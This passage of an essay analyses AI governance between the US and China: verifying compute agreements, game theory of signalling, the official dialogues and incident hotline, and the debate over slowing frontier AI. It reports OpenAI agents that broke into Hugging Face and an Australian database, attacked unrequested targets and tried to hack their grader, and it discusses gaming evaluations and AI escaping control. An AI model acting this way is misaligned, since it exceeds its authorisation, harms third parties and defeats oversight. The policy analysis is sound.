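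Repeating a training run doesn't produce exactly the same numbers, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that a developer's account of the run is false. Inspectors have to accept results that are close enough, which leaves some room to cheat. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick tests of a model's behaviour with occasional re-runs, but they tested their method only on models with up to 2 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. To rule out training that the developer never declared, inspectors would also need to account for what the chips were used for the rest of the time.

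Cankaya and colleagues propose a device to monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would turn all traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that reveal nothing useful about the contents. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later ask for the original data behind any of them. The operator could see exactly what the inspectors received, and neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The device is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving through the cables. It would not stop the training itself, and guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the results out of the building.

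Security features inside the chips could reveal the most, because a chip could keep a signed record of the code and data it used. These features also have the worst security problems. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security chip. They warn that a flaw built into hardware is often impossible to repair, and they put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at about $120 billion. Beijing would also have to trust that chips designed in America contained no hidden functions, and Washington would have to trust what Chinese chips reported.

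Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the methods based on chips, sensors and taps until research makes substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Governments would need special hardware in the data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use for confidential tests.

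Some of this work has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing is running another test on H100 servers, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo builds this kind of hardware, so it naturally favours more of it, but it also reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

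### People who might talk

If governments needed verification next month, they would have to rely mostly on people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A right to inspect can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no country has ever demanded one.

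Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Scher suggests paying informants, as the American financial regulator does, which gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Either government would probably call such an offer from the other an attempt to recruit spies.

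Interviews can expose a lie even when the people interviewed don't want to inform, because a large group finds it hard to keep a false story consistent. A government could respond by using a small team and watching it closely. This is becoming easier as AI takes over more research, although people still have to build and maintain the data centres.

Intelligence agencies can investigate the other side's AI without its permission. But an agency that discovers cheating may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source, so it may convince only its own government. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, supplied with declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. That seems sensible, since neither is likely to trust the other's reading of the evidence.

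### Inspection without theft

A country might refuse inspection even if it has no misconduct to hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries dispute territory. Country 1 thinks Country 2's army is probably weak, so it offers Country 2 a small share. If the army is in fact strong, Country 2 rejects the offer and they go to war. Country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors see its strength, but it refuses because they would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and Country 1 could then attack there.

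In one proposed solution, each side commits in advance to reveal its secrets and keep to the agreed deal only if the other has made a matching commitment. Computer programs that can read each other's commitments could do this, but governments have no equally reliable way to bind themselves.

AI inspections carry security risks. An inspector who can confirm how a company trained a model may also be able to steal it, and a list of data centres would help anyone planning sabotage. Companies have opposed inspections before. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

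Inspectors could be given the result of a check without seeing the evidence behind it. Baker and colleagues describe a secure room in which the inspectors provide and guard the computers, while the inspected country controls everything that leaves. The model and its training records could go in, and only a "pass" or "fail" would come out. Lawfare describes a smaller demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran tests on private data without revealing it to one another. These three were friendly and wanted the test to succeed. Rival governments would look much harder for flaws in the hardware, and Baker and colleagues expect current hardware to have some.

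*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries build AI data centres away from military bases and other computing, so that inspectors can examine them closely without seeing much else.

### Progress that needs only a few chips

Inspectors are much less likely to notice better software. Scher cites a study that found researchers had used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide to develop around half of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

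Inspectors would still have some chance of finding banned research, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models. A developer therefore has to test them on more chips, which are easier to detect. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If research became illegal, he expects total effort to fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. His estimate of how many people inspectors would need to watch will become less useful as AI does more of the research, because anyone with enough computing power can make copies of an AI that does research.

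Jakub Pachocki's proposal to base limits partly on pretraining loss avoids some of this difficulty, because loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. But a government could only measure the loss of models the other side handed over.

Even with full access to a model, inspectors might not know whether it was dangerous. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent test that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance.

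The United States and the Soviet Union also had to deal with secrecy and with progress that was hard to see. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years. Under SALT I, signed in 1972, each government relied on its own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. The two governments limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but left out warheads because they were not visible from above. Both countries then built missiles that carried several warheads each.

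An agreement that counted only AI chips would not limit gains from better software. SALT I had a similar gap, but it let each government check how many launchers the other had without admitting foreign inspectors. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors at its missile sites fifteen years later, under the 1987 treaty.

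## What has talking achieved so far?

The two governments would have to negotiate terms before inspectors could enter a data centre. Luo Ji thought that on Earth, talking ends the chain of suspicion after a link or two. Game theorists are less confident, because a hostile government can say the same things as a peaceful one. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since May 2024, which provides a short record to compare with the theory.

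### When free words can change behaviour

Game theorists use *cheap talk* for messages that anyone can send without any loss and that commit nobody to anything. Baliga and Sjöström proved that cheap talk can still help. According to the summary in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), it can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if countries that would race regardless are very rare.

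The simplified arms race game from earlier can show how this might work. Suppose a country now gains only 0.01 by racing alone and loses 1.5 by trusting wrongly. Without messages, fear again spreads until every country races. Now suppose each country first calls itself "soft" or "tough", and both understand the words as follows. If their answers differ, both race. If both say "tough", both hold back. If both say "soft", any country that meant it holds back.

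Two countries that both say "tough" can trust each other, because countries that bluff always say "soft". The most aggressive tenth of countries say "soft" so that their rival lowers its guard, and then they race. The next 8 per cent say "tough". They would prefer peace, but racing does them little harm, and they would rather accept a probable race than risk being caught unarmed. The other 82 per cent say "soft" and mean it.

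The countries that would otherwise spread fear to others have identified themselves by saying "tough". A country that hears "soft" still faces an 11 per cent chance that the other is bluffing. That risk would frighten it into racing if its cost of racing were below about 0.175, but every country that sincerely says "soft" has a cost above 0.18.

Neither side races in about two-thirds of pairs, compared with none before they talked. Both race in about a sixth. In the remaining sixth, a bluffer races against a rival that believed it, which could not have happened without talking. The game also has another outcome, in which both sides ignore the messages and race as before, so messages alone help only if each side expects the other to take them seriously.

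Brandon Yoder and William Spaniel give a different reason to take friendly words seriously in *Costly Concealment* (2022). They argue that a hostile state harms itself by sounding cooperative year after year, because it has to hide its real policy from many of the people who would carry it out. Years of consistently friendly statements can therefore reassure a rival even without concessions. This argument is little help between Washington and Beijing, because their officials praise the relationship one day and denounce each other's AI companies the next.

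### Messages that cost something, and may leak

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov study messages that do require the sender to give something up. In their model, two groups meet repeatedly. A "bad" group always fights, while a "normal" one prefers peace if it is sure enough that the other side won't attack. Each person's only knowledge of the past is one unreliable memory of what the other group did last time. Somebody who remembers an attack is tempted to strike first, but can send one of these messages as reassurance instead.

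As with the peaceful gestures in Kydd's models, sending the message has to require a moderate sacrifice. Even then, some bad groups imitate normal ones just often enough that the listener can't decide whether to trust the message.

Private messages of this kind make conflict between two normal groups less likely to start, but they don't shorten it once it has begun. Each generation remembers the fighting and fights again, until somebody mistakenly remembers peace. If memories are wrong 5 per cent of the time, a conflict lasts 20 meetings on average.

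Even a small chance that a message and its result will become public changes the long-run outcome. When people learn that a reassurance worked, later generations may trust each other permanently, which Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call a *peace trap*. A public failure can lead to a *conflict trap*, in which nobody believes a reassurance again. Either can happen under the same conditions, depending on how the public reacts. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore recommend public pledges only where one visible success would persuade people to forgive, and private channels otherwise.

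The word "trap" is a bit strong for real countries. In the model, no later event can overwrite the public record, but the United States and China have plenty of failures on record and their presidents still meet. The advice is still relevant to AI. If an American laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing heard about it privately, the two governments could treat it as a malfunction. If both publics heard at the same time, officials would find it much harder to accept an innocent explanation.

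### Geneva and Lima

Xi and President Biden agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI. According to the timeline in CCTV's World Weekly programme on the incident channel, the first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and dealt with AI's risks and global governance. Washington said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. There was no second meeting under Biden.

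The clearest result came that November in Lima, where the two presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words. The presidents also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but that commitment is too vague to tell whether either country has broken it.

The nuclear statement was easy to make. Neither country had said it wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war, and the statement included no way to check whether either was secretly preparing to. By Kydd's reasoning, it therefore reveals little about either side's intentions. Officials can still quote it to each other and build on it.

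Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, suggests that Britain, France and Russia could adopt the same principle, and that China and the United States could apply it to other strategic weapons (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, the English edition of the June essays). He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two sides to break the use of nuclear weapons down into steps, from deployment to the final decision, and work out where AI would be dangerous. That would be far more useful than a broader slogan, though he admits that secrecy and the difficulty of verification are obstacles.

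### From Beijing to Shenzhen

In May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The first session took place in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides, according to Wallstreetcn's report of a Chinese commerce ministry briefing.

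Bessent told CNBC that the US and China had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent Says China and US to Hold More AI Safety Talks in Shenzhen in Two Months") reports that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state hackers. He also said that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company's managers were to blame rather than the agents.

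The presidents confirmed the plan in Washington later that week. AI is seventh of the eight outcomes in Xinhua's Chinese-language list. According to the list, the two sides would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and establish a channel for AI incidents. Their militaries would also soon sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them.

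The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xinhua's list contains no such agreement and still uses "artificial intelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and four days after the visit he ordered the US government to stop using it. The name itself matters little, but two governments that give different accounts of what they agreed to call the technology may also have trouble agreeing on what counts as an incident.

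Before the November summit, Bessent set out more ambitious aims in a New York speech. The dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In the first, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and the drones chose their own targets,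 that would break the first version but comply with the second.

Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes neither version. It says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It attributes to Trump only a wish for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Nine days after the summit, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

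It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent and Xinhua described the presidents' meeting, but neither mentioned a separate session on AI or any result on testing models. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have counted the summit as the round.

| Meeting | In both accounts | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
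| Geneva, May 2024 | Talks on AI risks | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to US restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Same | Same |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue, incident channel | Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Keeps "artificial intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Interest in cooperating on AI | Humans involved in military decisions | AI under human control, with no military agreement |

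The two accounts match most closely on Lima, where the presidents agreed on a single narrow sentence. The military agreement of 2026 covers much more, but so far Bessent's description is the public's only source for its contents.

### What a hotline can do

The Moscow–Washington hotline is the model for the incident channel. During the Cuban missile crisis, before the hotline existed, sending, decoding and translating a long letter between the two leaders could take half a day. American and Soviet representatives signed a memorandum on the line in Geneva in June 1963, and it opened in August. The hotline was slow by modern standards, but its written messages left less room for mistranslation than a phone call and gave leaders time to think.

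The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, American aircraft took off to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why. Any Soviet forces that saw the planes could not have told their purpose just by watching them.

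Explanations of this kind matter even more for AI. Xiao warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that a fault in an AI system may look like a deliberate attack, and that there may be very little time to tell the difference. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, a hotline can correct a misperception about what has happened, but it can't remove mistrust, because a government that had launched an attack would also say it was an accident.

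A warning is stronger evidence of an accident if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, since an attacker would rarely want to alert its target. Suppose a Chinese AI agent gets into an American power company's computers, and Washington thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose Beijing would send an early warning after 60 per cent of accidents and a false one in only 5 per cent of attacks. If a warning comes, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises to 92 per cent. If none comes, it falls to 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real drawback of a channel that everyone expects to work, because silence then makes an attack seem more likely.

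Silence on a hotline may only mean that nobody has noticed an accident. According to CCTV, OpenAI took until August to discover its agent's June break-in at the Australian government database, and it told the Australians by email on 10 September. If the database had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report over a hotline for about two months, because it relies on companies to tell it about such accidents. In the example, if Beijing noticed and reported only 20 per cent of accidents in time, its silence would leave the chance of an accident at 46 per cent, close to where it began.

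Talking in a crisis also requires the other side to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Leaders who are angry, or who don't yet know what their own side has done, may prefer to say nothing.

Reports conflict on whether the AI channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told CCTV around the start of October that he understood it was already running. In November Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Until the two sides settle such things, officials will have to decide in the middle of an emergency whether it is serious enough to report.

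### Talks without the governments

Experts from the Tsinghua centre and Brookings kept talking during the two years when officials did not. Diplomats call such meetings *Track 2*, because the participants have no authority to negotiate. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, says the experts have discussed AI that escapes control, AI in cyberattacks, the risks of biological weapons and the meaning of technical terms. She finds that experts on both sides have similar worries, whatever their politics.

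This is evidence about the people who attend the talks, and people who fear AI's risks are more likely to attend. The glossaries the two sides have published are a more tangible result, and officials who want to define a reportable incident could start from them. It is harder to show that any official agreement came from these talks, because governments rarely say where they got an idea.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in *Foreign Policy* at the end of August 2026, Xiao set out her proposals for the official dialogue. She would begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, since neither government wants them to have better weapons. The two countries could draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and identify kinds of infrastructure that need protection. For faults in the most advanced systems, she proposes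 a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare tests and incident reports. She thinks the effects of AI on children, jobs and education may be the easiest subjects to discuss, because they are the least politically sensitive.

She notes that companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. Neither government has yet built much expertise of its own, so she proposes a modest hotline that would start with a named emergency contact in each relevant agency and grow into a more formal crisis system. The OpenAI case supports her, since the contacts would also need someone at each laboratory who would call them.

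She is unusually direct in criticizing both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for talks about substance rather than politics but has not published a clear agenda, which has let the Americans shape much of the discussion. She also wants researchers to be able to meet, online or in a third country, without fearing that an honest technical conversation will make it harder to travel later.

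Some of this has happened, at least on paper. The two governments agreed on a channel within a month of her article, and Bessent later said he expected them to exchange testing methods. They ignored her suggestion that neither side impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

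### The case against talking

A sceptic in Washington would see that suggestion as a condition of China's attendance. He Lifeng and Bessent handle tariffs as well as AI, so either can trade a promise on one for a concession on the other. China has also used their contacts to complain about American policy. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that in a call on 6 November He's side raised serious concern about new economic restrictions, and it does not mention AI.

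So far the talks don't seem to have won China any relief on chips. Xi met Trump despite the new rules, and Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists a trade truce until 10 January 2027, a $30 billion framework for tariff cuts and better communication on AI risks among the results of the earlier summits. The effect on tariffs is harder to judge, because nobody outside the negotiations can say whether one of these results was traded for another.

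Governments can also use talks to gather intelligence. An incident report shows which system failed and how quickly its owner noticed. Comparing tests could do more damage, because a government that knew exactly which tests its rival relied on could train a model to pass them. Both sides have this worry, which is a reason to share general methods but keep the actual test questions secret. It also gives each government a reason to report as little as possible through the incident channel, just when the other needs to hear from it.

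The remaining objection is that the country that is behind will use talks to slow the leader down while it catches up. There is little sign of this yet, because nobody has slowed down for the sake of the dialogue. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and after Shenzhen, Bessent still wanted American laboratories to stay ahead. Stalling would become a serious risk if the two governments started negotiating a pause and one stopped work before they had agreed how to verify that the other had stopped too.

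## Does the metaphor make cooperation look hopeless?

Somebody who thinks the other country is only stalling will find the dark forest a convenient picture, because Liu's hunters have nothing to gain by talking. But a speaker who says that the United States and China are in a dark forest may be making any of three claims:

1. Mistrust exists: neither government can be sure what the other intends.
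2. Conflict will follow: sooner or later the mistrust will lead to a fight, or to a race without limits.
3. Racing or striking is justified: the speaker's own country would be right to move first.

Luo Ji derives each of these claims from the one before it, so a listener who knows the novel may accept all three after hearing evidence only of mistrust. There was plenty of such evidence in 2026, including the quarrel over distillation and the accusations of psy-ops.

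Mistrust alone is not enough evidence to forecast a war. Great powers usually distrust each other but seldom go to war. Washington and Moscow distrusted each other for four decades without fighting a direct war. Mistrust can still be dangerous, since they were lucky at least once if the story of Arkhipov's submarine is right. In the simplified arms race model, the same small share of aggressive countries could produce a 20 per cent or a 100 per cent chance of a race, depending on how much a country lost by misplacing its trust.

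A forecast of conflict does not justify racing or striking. In 2026 Ferguson thought that Xi might move against Taiwan, and concluded that the superpowers needed arms control. Racing makes sense only if it leaves a country safer than its other options would, and a first strike makes sense only if it is likely to succeed and go unpunished. Whether either is morally right also depends on the harm to everyone else, which Luo Ji's axioms leave out.

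### Can a metaphor change somebody's mind?

These gaps in the argument matter more if a vivid metaphor can lead people to overlook them. Psychologists have tested this with metaphors for crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people what a city should do about a real virus or a real wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it.

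The researchers then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. Among those who read about a beast, 74 per cent proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The others favoured social reform. Only 3 per cent named the metaphor as the part that had influenced them most, while the great majority named the figures.

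Changing a single word in the opening sentence produced a similar gap, of 71 to 54 per cent. The gap vanished when people instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. The metaphor also affected which topics people chose to investigate. Forty per cent of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the virus group. This effect disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how readers take in what follows.

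In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same two researchers reported an effect even when people chose from a list of policies. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers failed to reproduce it in four experiments. They added a neutral version, which called crime just a "problem", and versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have reinforced the opening metaphor.

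They scored each person from 0 (both of the top two choices were reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement). Their first three experiments had about 250 people each and less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, so they designed the fourth to find one. Its 1,026 participants scored an average of 1.05 after reading "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". Reading about crime did move people towards enforcement, whichever word they read. In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and from 0.75 to 1.15.

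Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five policies had changed in meaning. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch schemes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 they rated them closer to reform. The two researchers reclassified the schemes and combined part of the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new one of their own. Under the new classification, 34.0 per cent of the beast group chose enforcement, against 29.6 per cent of the virus group. Under the old classification, the same data showed a difference in the opposite direction, which weakens the evidence for an effect.

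They also ran a cleaner experiment, in which 521 people chose between more police patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent in the virus group. Their statistical test just reached significance, but it tested whether the share of all answers matching the metaphor differed from 50 per cent. When the two groups are compared directly, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twelve. The gap was also much smaller than the one between Republicans (70.7 per cent) and Democrats (48.8 per cent), although the 2011 paper had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between the parties.

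A metaphor may well shift opinion, but probably by a few percentage points. The dark forest could have a larger effect than a single word, because it comes with a long story and an explicit argument. Its effect could also be smaller than it seems, because people choose their metaphors, and someone who already distrusts China or America is more likely to pick this one. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving people the same report on the AI rivalry with different opening metaphors and asking whether they support talks. It would need about 660 people for each metaphor to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like the one between 61.0 and 53.4 per cent.

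Steen and colleagues' incidental finding may be the more useful one here. If reading about rising crime makes people tougher on crime whatever anyone calls it, then reading that a rival is catching up may alarm them whether or not the rivalry is described as a dark forest.

### Does talk of a race cause one?

In Washington the usual metaphor is a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The article cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the American government for billions of dollars that year. According to the report, he warned intelligence officials that China already had its own "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but one official decided that this was a sales pitch.

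Other companies found the story useful too. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

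People have also used the story to justify opposite policies, so it gives little help in choosing between them. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, used it to argue that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones.

Transformer doubts that Beijing is running the race that Americans describe. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for the technology, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, which countries adopt over decades, rather than to a bomb that one country gets first. This is good evidence about the state's plans but weaker evidence about Chinese companies. Several of their chief executives do want to build AGI, and one company was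 only about two months behind the best public American models when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The article's most serious charge is that the story could be a "self-fulfilling prophecy", but the evidence for this is thinner. Its most direct example is a single remark from a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the release of Trump's AI Action Plan, which opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark describes a plausible way for American rhetoric to weaken the Chinese officials and scholars whom Americans would most like to see win that argument.

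Talk of a race can cause one only if the two countries could also have settled on restraint. In the assurance game, with the payoffs used earlier, a government should hold back if it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival will do the same, and race if it thinks the chance is 40 per cent. A few years of speeches about an unavoidable race could lower its estimate from 60 to 40 per cent, and the rival would hear those speeches too. If a government would do better by racing whatever its rival did, it would race with or without the speeches.

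Another race has little to do with China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames it on a handful of lightly regulated American companies competing for customers and investors, and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. He points out that Anthropic was leading this commercial race and preparing to list its shares while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace.

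### Amodei's case and Bauschard's reply

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay Karpf was answering, makes the most developed case for slowing down while staying ahead of China. It gives two reasons to slow down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

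He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

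China limits how far this can go. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, a reply published the next day, explains that under Amodei's plan, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei says these projects would take the risks American companies were avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

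By Raschka's count, the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind in early December. Unless American laboratories had much better models in private, a slowdown that used up that lead would last three months, far short of Amodei's year or two. That is why he also wants to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes him as expecting such measures to widen America's lead significantly over three to five years.

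The newspaper's expert, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while treating its progress as a threat. Xiang goes too far, because the United States kept strategic technology from the Soviet Union while negotiating arms control with it. But Amodei's plan does require China to accept limits from a country that is openly trying to increase its lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made the opposite complaint, that the plan helps China.

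Bauschard grants that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need AI to defend themselves. He objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories or better cyber defences, and the leading model in September may be second in October. A lead matters only if it gives one side a specific advantage, such as the ability to break into the other's weapons systems in a way the other cannot detect or repair.

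He is less convincing on drones. He says a better model wouldn't bring military domination by itself, because drones need minerals, factories and engineers as well as software. That is true, but China already has enormous factories. If software is the main thing it lacks, that makes a Chinese lead in AI more dangerous.

Bauschard also finds a tension in the essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If they won't, winning the race gives a country no reliable weapon. Amodei could answer that both dangers are possible and that a careful developer is more likely to keep control. That would be a good reason to want careful developers in the lead, but it wouldn't justify their hurrying.

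The objection closest to the dark forest, which Ferguson also raised, is that an American lead could frighten Beijing into moving first. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were nearing AGI. Amodei sees a lead as time to work on safety, but Chinese leaders could see it as a sign that their chance to act is running out. Both views could be sincere, which is why a security dilemma is so hard to escape.

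A better word than "race" would not solve the problem, though critics of race talk sometimes write as if it would. A rival with advanced hacking tools has them whatever anyone calls the relationship, and a government that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result in the assurance game. A response to Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead should therefore address capabilities and intentions as well as language. The same is true of his fear of uncontrolled AI, which politicians do not answer by calling it a conspiracy.

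In November he restated the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which praised the new incident hotline with China and called for "holding the line on export controls". He still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### Other pictures of the same rivalry

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The earlier example in which racing carried a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe works this way. Even against a rival that held back, racing scored 8 and restraint 7. Reassurance can't solve this problem, because each side would race even if it trusted the other to hold back. A penalty for racing could solve it. With a penalty of 2 points, a country would get only 6 by racing against a rival that held back, so a country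 that expected restraint from its rival would do better to hold back too.

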